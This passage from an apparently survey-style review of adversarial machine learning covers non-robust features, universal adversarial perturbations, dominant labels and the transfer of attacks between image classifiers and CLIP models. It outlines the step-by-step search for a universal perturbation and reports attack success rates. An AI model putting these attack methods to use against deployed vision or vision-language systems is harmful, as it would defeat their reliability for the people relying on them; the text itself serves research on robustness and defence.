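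The low score is good evidence that usefulness depends on the training method, but weaker evidence that the features contain no real information about the classes. Representing a pattern that barely affects the pixels does little to help a network fill in missing patches, whereas labels single that pattern out. Li and colleagues' supplementary results fit this reading. When they extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.0%, while a network trained on them with labels reached only 18.7%. So each method seems to have faint patterns of its own. The difference between the methods is also a matter of degree. As Li and colleagues removed the parts of the contrastive attack that distinguish it from an ordinary one, accuracy under attack fell from 70.3% to 33.2%. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*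 (2024) reports another limit, for networks that train on a single class and have to flag anything outside it.

In ordinary labelled training, the finding also holds for medical images, not just small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five medical collections, including tissue slides and X-rays, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The new networks did better than guessing on all five. They reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are averages of the accuracy on each class, used because some classes are much more common than others. Mouton and colleagues attribute the results to non-robust features alone. However, they did not run the permuted-label version,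 so robust features may account for part of the accuracy, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered without an attacker. On clean tissue slides, an ordinarily trained network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. After blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 45.8% against 24.9%. Under these corruptions, networks trained only on the relabelled adversarial images fell to slightly above chance on four of the five collections. At least in these images, features that a computed perturbation can reverse often seem fragile under cruder changes too. But adversarial training changes a network in more than one way, and the pneumonia X-rays fit neither pattern.

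A feature that helps a network on average can still cause errors on some unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors there to non-robust features.

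## One perturbation that sends many classes to the same wrong label

In the relabelling experiments, the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each picture, so the class information could lie in the perturbation itself or arise only when the perturbation and its picture combine. A universal perturbation helps distinguish these two possibilities because it is one fixed pattern that changes a network's label for most pictures.

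### Building the pattern step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues described the first method in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They look for a pattern *v* that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \xi, \qquad P_{x\sim\mu}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation, μ is the distribution of natural images, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, which counts every changed label, including the occasional change from a wrong label to the right one. The search runs as follows.

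1. Start with *v* = 0 and a set of training images. The main experiments used 10,000 from ImageNet, about ten per class.
2. Add *v* to the next image. If the label has already changed, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries this perturbed image across the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's label changes.
4. Add the extra change to *v*, and project *v* back inside the budget.
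5. Go through the set again until *v* fools the desired share of it.

The procedure never names a wrong label, since each step heads for whichever boundary is closest.

When each pixel value could change by at most 10 steps out of 255, the resulting patterns fooled six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images that the search had not used. The pattern's direction matters. At an L2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, a universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images and a random one on 10%. Patterns made for one network also fooled the other five, at rates between 39.2% and 74.0%. Shuffling the training images produced different patterns that were nearly perpendicular to one another.

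A perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, had a fooling rate above 30% on GoogLeNet. Newer methods do better with so little data. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that its perturbation, computed on AlexNet from 500 images, had an average fooling rate of 60.0% over five networks, including AlexNet, compared with 25.4% for the original method.

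### Where the images go

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class *i* to class *j* if most perturbed images of class *i* received label *j*. The graph fell into separate pieces, and within each piece nearly all the arrows pointed to one label, called a dominant label. One piece consisted mostly of indoor objects, such as pillows, refrigerators and televisions, so the original image still had some influence on which wrong label it received.

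Later attacks concentrate the errors further. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) measured the share of all perturbed ImageNet validation images that received the label the model assigned most often. The models they tested included DeiT, a family of vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters over the picture.

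| Network | Type | Fooling rate | Share given the top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 97.8% | 35.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Convolutional | 91.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 98.5% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 96.2% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 95.6% | 86.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | Transformer | 92.5% | 78.1% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 85.6% | 79.3% |

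Without a perturbation, each of the 1,000 classes would have 0.1% of the images. Dominant labels also occur in vision transformers, although their strength varies a good deal among both transformers and convolutional networks. GoogLeNet, VGG16 and the closely related VGG19 shared the dominant label "brain coral", while each of the other six networks had its own.

### Do dominant labels fill more of image space?

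Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space and so are easy to reach from most photographs. If so, random changes should often reach them too, and the dominant label should not depend on which images the search uses.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested both predictions on VGG16. Their universal perturbation made the model label 90.1% of images "brain coral". With random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels, the model gave that label to only 50 of the 50,000 images. When they computed perturbations from images of a single class, repeated runs mostly produced the same dominant label, but using a different class produced a different one.

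In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) made a more direct check on a network that sorts short sound recordings into twelve classes, mostly spoken commands. The network labelled all one million random inputs "silence", which was never a dominant label.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that volume alone explains why one label dominates. The dominant label could still lie close to most photographs in a few directions that random noise almost never hits, but that explanation depends on direction rather than volume and is similar to the sensitivity account below.

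### The picture as noise

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a universal perturbation is a strong feature and that the picture beneath it acts like noise. In a linear classifier, as in the two-class weighted sum, adding *v* changes the logits of every picture by the same amounts. Suppose it raises the "brain coral" logit by 30 and no other logit by more than 5. The classifier then labels as "brain coral" every picture whose "brain coral" logit was less than 25 below the highest logit.

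Real networks are not linear, so Zhang and colleagues measured how much the picture and the perturbation each influence the output. They fed VGG19 the picture, the perturbation and their sum separately, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits for each part and the logits for the sum. A correlation near 1 means that the part largely determines the network's response, and a correlation near 0 means that it has little influence. To check this measure, they added 1,000 pairs of photographs together. The network gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases the matching photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

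Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range left the picture's correlation at 0.91. A universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" reduced it to nearly zero, and the perturbation's own correlation was much higher. Untargeted universal perturbations also outweighed the picture, but less completely. When a perturbation was computed for a single picture, the picture remained the stronger influence, and the logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the sum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong class only together with its picture.

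These correlations come from one randomly chosen photograph, but broader measurements agree with them. In the 2021 study, the logits for the universal perturbation alone almost matched the average logits over all perturbed validation images. Ye and colleagues showed their nine networks only the perturbation, and all nine returned its dominant label.

If pictures serve only as background, the search for a perturbation should work with almost any pictures. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for VGG16 from ImageNet and from three unrelated photograph collections. The share of ImageNet test images that received the target label was 75.0% with ImageNet and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the others. Plain white images and random noise worked less well. In the 2021 study, artificial mosaics gave an average fooling rate of 84.1% over five networks, against 61.4% for uniform random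 noise. Pictures are therefore not fully equivalent to noise. The perturbation has to overcome edges and textures, and a search using images without them produces a weaker one. Perturbations also tend to fail on the same images. Each of five perturbations for VGG16 left the labels of about 1,300 to 1,400 of the 50,000 validation images unchanged, and any two of these groups shared more than 1,000 images. These images tended to contain strong edges or repeated patterns.

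Ye and colleagues connect universal perturbations with neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained networks to give all images of a class nearly the same values in the last layer before the logits. They search for a perturbation that makes these values less similar to the original ones. With one training image per class instead of fifty, fooling rates were less than one percentage point lower. Neural collapse explains why a perturbation that works on one dog image works on others, but not why dogs and trucks end up with the same label.

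### Directions to which the network is most sensitive

The picture-as-noise account does not explain why the dominant label is "brain coral" rather than "sea lion". Vadillo and colleagues suggest that the search finds the class whose patterns affect the network most strongly for their size.

In the original study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images and scaled them all to the same length. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions these perturbations had most in common. A random vector built from the top 100 directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. Decision boundaries near quite different photographs must therefore be partly parallel. The group's follow-up, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017),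 found that universal perturbations lie along directions in which the boundary curves towards the images, so that a shorter step crosses it. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, linked such directions to particular classes by showing that moving images far enough along one of them, forwards or backwards, gave its class the highest score.

Vadillo and colleagues tested the link with dominance on their speech network. In nine of ten runs, the dominant class was "left", "unknown" or both. When they barred the search from moving towards "left", "unknown" became the most common wrong answer in nine of ten runs. When they barred both, the most common wrong answers became "up", "right" and "go". They also made perturbations without using any recordings, by maximising the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to a chosen class. Those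 for "left" and "unknown" fooled the network on 32.6% and 30.3% of recordings on average, while those for the other ten classes fooled it on 16.9% to 25.5%. When they repeated the singular value analysis, the strongest shared directions mostly pushed recordings towards the same two classes.

Ye and colleagues report a similar result for images rather than sound. They aimed universal perturbations for VGG16 at ten randomly chosen classes and at "brain coral". Between 72.7% and 83.7% of images received the target label for the random classes, compared with 93.7% for "brain coral". This gap suggests that some classes serve better than others as the strong feature.

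The two accounts are compatible because the picture-as-noise account describes what happens once the pattern exists, while the sensitivity account predicts which class the search will find. The sensitivity account can explain why the dominant label changed with the training class only if sensitivity also depends on the starting images. Why the network is more sensitive to some classes than to others remains unexplained.

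### Recognisable patterns that teach little

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that universal perturbations are poor at teaching a new network the class they target, although they might be expected to do this especially well if they are features of that class. The experiments used ten broad ImageNet classes and targeted perturbations of L2 length up to 6. When magnified, the universal perturbations showed dog and cat heads, birds and outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective. Universal perturbations still had some effect after a shift of several pixels, while perturbations for single images fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight.

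Park and colleagues then repeated the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on single-image perturbations scored 74.5% on clean test images, and networks trained on universal ones scored 23.2%, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy was 34.3% when 16 images shared a perturbation and 19.1% when 256 did, although the patterns became easier to recognise as more images shared them. Accuracy fell possibly because a pattern that must work on every picture can use only a few of the cues for a class, while separate perturbations can use different cues on different pictures and so give a new network more to learn from. Robust features may account for part of both the single-image and universal scores, since Goh criticised this random-label design.

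A universal perturbation can be made to target only some classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, computed single patterns that fool a network on a chosen group of classes and have limited influence on the rest. Limiting that influence has to be an explicit goal of the search. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) notes that a pattern computed only to fool a network on one class still fools it very effectively on the others.

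### One perturbation, a different label for each picture

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, went further and looked for one perturbation *P* that gives each picture on a list its own chosen label. The search uses gradient descent to minimise the average loss for the chosen labels:

$$\mathcal{L}(P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(X_i+P),\,c_i^*\big),$$

where $c_i^*$ is the label chosen for picture $X_i$ and CE is the usual classification loss. Fort used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and chose the labels at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For lists of up to about 160 pictures, 200 steps were enough to give every picture its chosen label. Images of pure random noise worked equally well.

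A linear classifier could not do this. Changing a cat picture's label to "dog" requires the perturbation to raise the "dog" logit by more than the "cat" logit, and changing a dog picture's label to "cat" requires the opposite. Random labels for 160 pictures almost certainly include conflicts of this kind, so the network must respond differently to the same perturbation on different pictures.

The label therefore depends on the network, the picture, the pattern and the pattern's strength, so a perturbation does not contain a class in the way that a photograph of a sea lion contains a sea lion. In another of Fort's experiments, adding one perturbation to an aeroplane picture at one, two, three, four and five times its original strength produced five different labels, all chosen in advance. Universal perturbations behave as if they contained a class because the search requires one pattern to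 work on thousands of varied pictures, so the pattern cannot rely on the details of each one.

Fort's result shows what is possible rather than what usual attacks do. The perturbations were well above the common limit of 8/255, and Fort counted successes on the same pictures used to find them. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the number of pictures that one perturbation could control, so multi-attacks may depend partly on quirks of a single network, as Nakkiran's perturbations do.

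Fort also estimates how many regions with a confident label surround each picture. If the label in each region is random, a perturbation gives all *n* pictures their chosen labels with probability $(1/C)^n$, where *C* is the number of classes. Success then requires about $C^n$ regions, or $10^{300}$ for 100 pictures and 1,000 classes. This assumes that the surroundings of different pictures are unrelated. Dominant labels are evidence against this, so the figure is at best a rough guide.

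### Models that match pictures with text

CLIP models learn from captioned pictures. One network turns the picture into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the label whose text vector is closest to the picture's vector. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used a pool of 64 CLIP models to compute universal perturbations of at most 12/255. A single perturbation removed 75.6% of the original accuracy on average across nine other CLIP models and eight image collections.

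Many of these patterns look to people like buildings with scraps of nonsense text, but CLIP models associate them with unrelated concepts, including some related to cheese. This fits the idea that the perturbation acts as a feature in its own right. However, the loss of accuracy is only indirect evidence of dominant labels, because accuracy can fall without the wrong answers concentrating on one label. Huang and colleagues also made targeted versions that steer models towards a particular description, but there the models give a common answer because the attacker chose it.

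Universal perturbations transfer better between some models than others. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer between image-text models remains limited in some settings, particularly at small perturbation budgets. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that patterns designed for convolutional networks have limitations on vision transformers. Ye and colleagues found that patterns from convolutional networks fooled the DeiT models on at most 32.3% of images, and patterns from one DeiT model fooled another on at most 36.8%.

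## Whether a second model gives the same wrong label

Most reported transfer rates for universal perturbations measure only whether a second network changes its answer. If a perturbation carries information about a class, the second network's new answer should often be that class. Researchers have tested this mainly with perturbations computed for single pictures, and their results depend a good deal on how they count.

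### How to count a transfer

If the source model labels an altered image of a cat "dog" and the receiving model labels it "frog", an untargeted transfer rate counts that as a success, whereas a targeted rate counts only cases where the receiving model gives the label the attacker chose.

The transfer rate also depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose 1,000 pictures are attacked, and the receiving model gets 100 wrong before the attack and another 200 only after it. Counting every wrong answer gives a transfer rate of 30%, and leaving out the 100 early errors gives 22%. If the attack fooled the source model on 500 of the remaining 900 pictures, including those 200, and we count only these 500, the rate is 40%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models in all 306 ordered pairs, included pictures on which the attack had failed to fool the source model.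 It also found that transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Perturbations made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 fooled VGG-16 much less often.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them under common settings, with 1,000 pictures, a budget of 16/255 and usually a ResNet-50 as the source. Their success rate counts every altered picture that the receiving model gets wrong. Three simple attacks scored between 36.5% and 57.9% on VGG-16, but 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on an adversarially trained model. The similarity of the last three rates suggests that the adversarially trained model would misclassify most of those pictures even without an attack. Targeted attacks on this model succeeded at most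 0.3% of the time, apart from one entry of 45.2% that looks like an untargeted rate entered by mistake.

Wang, Ge and colleagues point out other faults in published comparisons. Some experimenters leave the pixel values of the altered pictures unrounded, although a real attacker would have to save an image file, which rounds them. Others use old ResNet weights that are easier to fool than the current ones. Several newer attacks don't beat older ones under the same settings.

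### Why a chosen label is harder

A perturbation only has to raise some wrong logit above the correct one to fool the receiving model. To produce a chosen label, it has to raise that label's logit above all the others, even though the attacker never used the receiving model's gradients.

Suppose both models give a picture the logits 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 2 for "truck", and the receiving model responds to any perturbation 60% as strongly as the source. An untargeted attack will probably raise the "dog" logit, since "dog" is the nearest wrong class. Raising it by 4 on the source raises it by 2.4 on the receiving model, so both models label the picture "dog". A targeted attack towards "truck" might need to add 9 to the "truck" logit on the source. This adds only 5.4 to the same logit on the receiving model, which still labels the picture "cat" because its "truck" logit is only 7.4. The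 targeted attack fails to transfer even though both models respond to the same patterns.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) already listed the gap between the two kinds of attack as an established finding. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 500 pictures that every model classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the average success of attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 and tested on three networks of other designs. OPS is an attack that varies its input during the search to make transfer more likely.

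| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Target label, 16/255 | Target label, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

Projected gradient descent succeeded on the ResNet-50 itself at least 99% of the time in all four settings, so the low figures are due to poor transfer rather than a failed attack.

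A better attack can raise these rates. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack called L2T, which transforms the picture in varying ways before each gradient step, produced the target label on 80.5% of pictures for VGG-16 and 41.5% for a vision transformer. L2T beat the methods designed for targeted attacks, although it was not designed for them itself. A low targeted rate may therefore mean that the search fitted the source model too closely, and a better search can find more of what the two models have in common.

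### Same and different mistakes

An untargeted attack has no target label, but one can still ask whether the two models make the same error. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call it a same mistake if the receiving model gives the source model's wrong label and a different mistake if it gives another wrong label. They count only pictures that both models classify correctly at first and that fool the source model after the attack. If *y* is the true label, $y_1$ the source model's wrong label and $F_2(x')$ the receiving model's answer to the altered picture, the two ratios are

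$$P\big(F_2(x')=y_1\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(F_2(x')\notin\{y,\,y_1\}\big).$$

Their sum is the fooled ratio, the ordinary untargeted transfer rate.

Waseda and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have ten classes each. For the two photograph collections, they trained networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They also made pairs of very similar models by retraining each design from the same starting weights and by saving earlier versions of the source model partway through its training. They then ran one-step and ten-step attacks, both targeted and untargeted, on 2,000 test pictures.

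Most of the receiving models' errors were same mistakes, meaning that the receiving model gave the same wrong label as the source. Same mistakes were more frequent when the two models belonged to the same family or when the receiving model was an earlier version of the source. The correlation between the same-mistake ratio and the fooled ratio exceeded 0.99 in every case, but this is less informative than it looks because the fooled ratio includes same mistakes. If the rate of other mistakes varies little, the two ratios will almost necessarily rise together.

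The two models gave different wrong labels less often than they gave the same one. But even when they had the same design and starting weights, a one-step targeted attack on STL-10 produced different wrong labels on about 20% of pictures. Larger perturbations made the models give the same wrong label more often, while the share of pictures with different wrong labels stayed level or rose. So weak perturbations alone don't explain the disagreement.

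The chance rate of 11% for ten classes is probably too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong label. A model that tends to confuse cats with dogs will often output "dog" when anything disturbs a picture of a cat. The labels it gives under blur or random noise would be a fairer comparison.

The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* describes an experiment on aircraft photographs with 100 classes, one for each aircraft variant, so chance agreement is about 1%. Untargeted attacks still caused many cases in which both models gave the same wrong label. When the two models' labels differed, they tended to be variants from the same manufacturer, so resemblance between classes seems to play a part. Targeted attacks towards randomly chosen classes are a cleaner test, because a random target usually doesn't resemble the original. With a ResNet-18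 as the source, 6.0% to 9.8% of VGG-16's errors repeated the ResNet-18's wrong label, depending on the attack. This effect is weak, but six to ten times chance. Confusion between similar aircraft may still explain part of it, because the source model's wrong label may not be the target.

### One picture, two wrong labels

If perturbations contain non-robust features of the wrong class, we would expect a second model to make the same mistake as the first. Waseda and colleagues explain different mistakes by proposing that one perturbation can contain features of several classes. Part of the change to a cat picture may be associated with dogs and part with frogs. A model then labels the picture "dog" or "frog" depending on which part it gives more weight.

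To test this, they attacked two models at once by adding the models' gradients, with a separate target label for each model. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the altered pictures made both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 predict their respective targets. For perturbation learning, they then made two training sets from the same pictures, each labeled with one model's targets, and trained new networks on each set. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test pictures.

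| Models attacked together | Target labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Those for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Those for the first | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Those for the second | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | Those for the first | 63.5% | 68.8% |
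| Two VGG-16s | Those for the second | 11.0% | 73.1% |

A new VGG-16 learned the true classes from either set of labels every time, so the pictures must have carried usable information about two wrong classes at once. A ResNet-18 reached 63.5% on labels aimed at the first of the two VGG-16s, which suggests that it can use at least some of the features a VGG-16 relies on. The two results near 10%, which is chance, may therefore come from training that went wrong.

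The attack was designed to add both sets of features, so the experiment shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for the different mistakes caused by ordinary attacks on a single model.

A calculation in the supplement uses 1,000 features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and an average of +0.11 for one class and −0.11 for the other. Model A weights the features 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and model B uses the same weights in reverse order. Each classifies about 99.9% of clean inputs correctly. An attacker then shifts the first 500 features by 0.22 towards the wrong class, which reverses their averages. Model A depends mostly on the other 500 and is still right about 93% of the time, while model B is right about 7% of the time. Both models learned the same task from the same features, so this difference comes only from how they weight them.

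### Shared features and shared directions

Ilyas and colleagues also used perturbation learning to explain why perturbations computed on one network fool some architectures more often than others. They trained five architectures on wrongly labelled adversarial pictures made with a ResNet-50 and measured how well each classified clean pictures. They also measured how often perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the wrongly labelled pictures were also fooled more often.

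This is what we would expect if networks share non-robust features, since a network can learn from the perturbations only if it picks up the patterns in them. But the sample has only five architectures, and one is the source model's own. Networks with similar architectures may respond similarly for reasons that have little to do with the data, which would raise both measurements together. A transfer rate alone can't show whether shared features or similar architectures caused the transfer. A failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, since Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but not near-copies of it.

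*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies the directions of perturbations instead of their success rates. It estimates that the adversarial perturbations around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, so an attacker can combine about 25 mutually perpendicular directions. A significant fraction of this space was shared between two different models. The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, because two flat 25-dimensional spaces placed at random among the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture would almost certainly have no direction in common.

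Tramèr and colleagues also found that the two models' decision boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, not only adversarial ones. The overlap may therefore be part of a general similarity between models that learned the same task. Waseda and colleagues adapted this boundary measure to their own pairs of models and found that the closer two boundaries were along the source model's attack direction, the more often the pair made the same mistake, with correlations stronger than −0.90. Their plots also show that the boundaries between two wrong classes can be in similar places in both models. Measuring the distance to the first wrong answer doesn't capture this similarity.

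### Slightly robust source models

The choice of source model can matter more than the choice of attack. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 source models that differed only in the L2 budget of their adversarial training, starting from zero (a standard network). They chose 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, assigned each a random target label, and limited the perturbations to 16/255. The table gives the share of pictures that were classified as their target label.

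| Receiving model | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1 is tiny for images of this size, but it quadrupled the success rate on ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of the source model's design.

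The likely reason is that a standard network can be attacked easily in many directions, many of which work only on that network. Slight adversarial training makes these directions less useful, so the search has to change features that are somewhat harder to reverse, which other networks tend to use too. Much stronger training makes the source model ignore most non-robust features, including those that standard receiving models still use. The search then doesn't change those features, and transfer declines. Transfer was highest with a training budget of about 0.1 for convolutional receivers and a larger budget for the transformers.

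To check this, Springer and colleagues altered one picture until it produced the same response as a second, unrelated picture in the source model's last layer before the logits. They then measured how similar the receiving model's responses to the two pictures were, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the responses point in the same direction. For VGG-16, the similarity was 0.33 with a standard source, 0.53 with a source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at 5. For the vision transformer, it also rose and then fell, from 0.07 to about 0.21 and back down to 0.09.

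So a perturbation made on a slightly robust source model transfers many internal features, not just the final label. The test still measures transfer, though in finer detail, and all the source models were ResNet-50s. It supports the account of overlapping features but doesn't show where the overlap comes from.

### Attacks between adversarially trained models

Springer and colleagues also tested their targeted perturbations on adversarially trained networks. Perturbations made using a standard source network had almost no effect, but those made using more robust source networks succeeded substantially more often. Two later studies tested such pairs of source and target networks with untargeted attacks.

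Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures at a budget of 2/255. To test transfer, they created attacks at 16/255 on four small source networks and tried them on eight larger receiving networks, using a standard and an adversarially trained version of each network. The figures are the receiving models' average accuracy, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

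| Source | Adversarially trained receivers | Standard receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained sources did more damage to both kinds of receiver. Awad and colleagues also conclude that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another, because 13.2% is lower than 26.6%. That comparison is less reliable because their adversarially trained networks classified only 50% to 72% of clean pictures correctly, and their procedure doesn't remove pictures that a receiver got wrong before they were perturbed.

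Wang, Zheng and colleagues did remove them. Among four adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, perturbations computed on one fooled another on an average of 5.8% of pictures at 4/255 and 37.2% at 16/255. The rate at 4/255 is low partly because even direct attacks of that size fooled these classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures. Perturbations from one transformer, Swin-B, fooled another, ViT-B, on 13.6%, about a third of the rate for a direct attack. By contrast, perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4%, even though the two have the same architecture.

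The two studies found an effect in the same direction and differ mainly in its size. Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget and the treatment of early errors, and some of the rest comes from the models. A direct attack at 4/255 cut the accuracy of Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained DenseNet-201 from 64.9% to 15.4%, so their networks were much easier to fool than the RobustBench ones.

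Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a perturbation of 16/255 may simply degrade the image so much that many models fail without sharing any particular weakness. But size can't fully explain the failures, because at that budget, projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, against 6.2% for the attack on a standard ResNet-50 in the earlier table. Awad and colleagues suggest why the attack on Swin-B transferred better. Their adversarially trained networks relied on visible parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while the standard ones relied more on fine texture and background. A perturbation that disturbs the head and legs affects something nearly every model uses.

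Both studies provide good evidence of a shared weakness, but neither records whether the adversarially trained classifiers gave the same wrong label.

### Models with different labels

All of these comparisons assume that both models choose from the same list of labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021), Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested models that had no labels in common. They first worked out which of the source model's classes correspond to which of the receiving model's. To make the receiving model give a certain label, they picked a closely related source class and altered the picture until the source model represented it like a member of that class. Some of these attacks produced the intended label, so a perturbation can carry class information to a model that has no label for the source class.

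If two models have different label sets, the experimenter has to decide which labels correspond. They could match classes by meaning, pairing "tabby" with "lynx", or by behaviour, pairing "tabby" with whatever label the second model gives clean pictures of tabbies. A poor match can make transfer look weaker than it is. CLIP avoids part of this problem because the experimenter can supply the source model's class names as text. Even with a shared list, two wrong labels may match only in part. If one model labels an altered aircraft image a Boeing 737-700 and the other labels it a different Boeing, both give the same wrong manufacturer but different wrong variants.

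### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Neural networks learn their features from similar data by similar methods, so transfer to a classifier that works quite differently would be informative. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested classifiers based on histograms of oriented gradients. This older technique divides a picture into small cells and measures how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. A simple classifier, such as a decision tree or a support vector machine, then uses only these measurements.

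The perturbations were computed on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on four count-based classifiers and a small neural network that used the same counts. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the one-step attack reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The most accurate classifier fell from 86.2% to 59.8%, while AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, fell from 90% to 77%.

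In every case the one-step attack did more damage than projected gradient descent. This happened even with AlexNet, which kept 83% under projected gradient descent, although Hsain and colleagues present the reversal as peculiar to hand-designed features. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already suggested that, for neural networks, the methods that fool the source model most reliably may transfer worst. An iterative search has more opportunity to fit the details of one network.

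The experiment is weak evidence of shared features. The classifiers seem to have been tested on their training pictures. One scored 74.3% in that test but only 33.4% on held-out pictures in cross-validation. More importantly, a one-step attack moves nearly every pixel value up or down by the full budget, which creates many small false edges, and edges are the only input these classifiers use. Random changes of the same size might lower their accuracy nearly as much. Hsain and colleagues did not run that control, and they recorded only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the perturbations carried the wrong class or only scrambled the edge counts.

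## Theories and toy models of the mechanism

Experiments on trained networks show that perturbations carry across labels, but they seldom show why, because nobody knows all the features these networks use. Researchers know a toy model's features exactly, and can sometimes prove what an attack will do to it. But toy models leave out most of what real networks do, so their predictions need to be tested on networks that classify photographs.

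### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues put their account of non-robust features into mathematical form with two overlapping clouds of points. Each point belongs to class *y* = +1 or *y* = −1 with equal probability, and its position follows a normal distribution:

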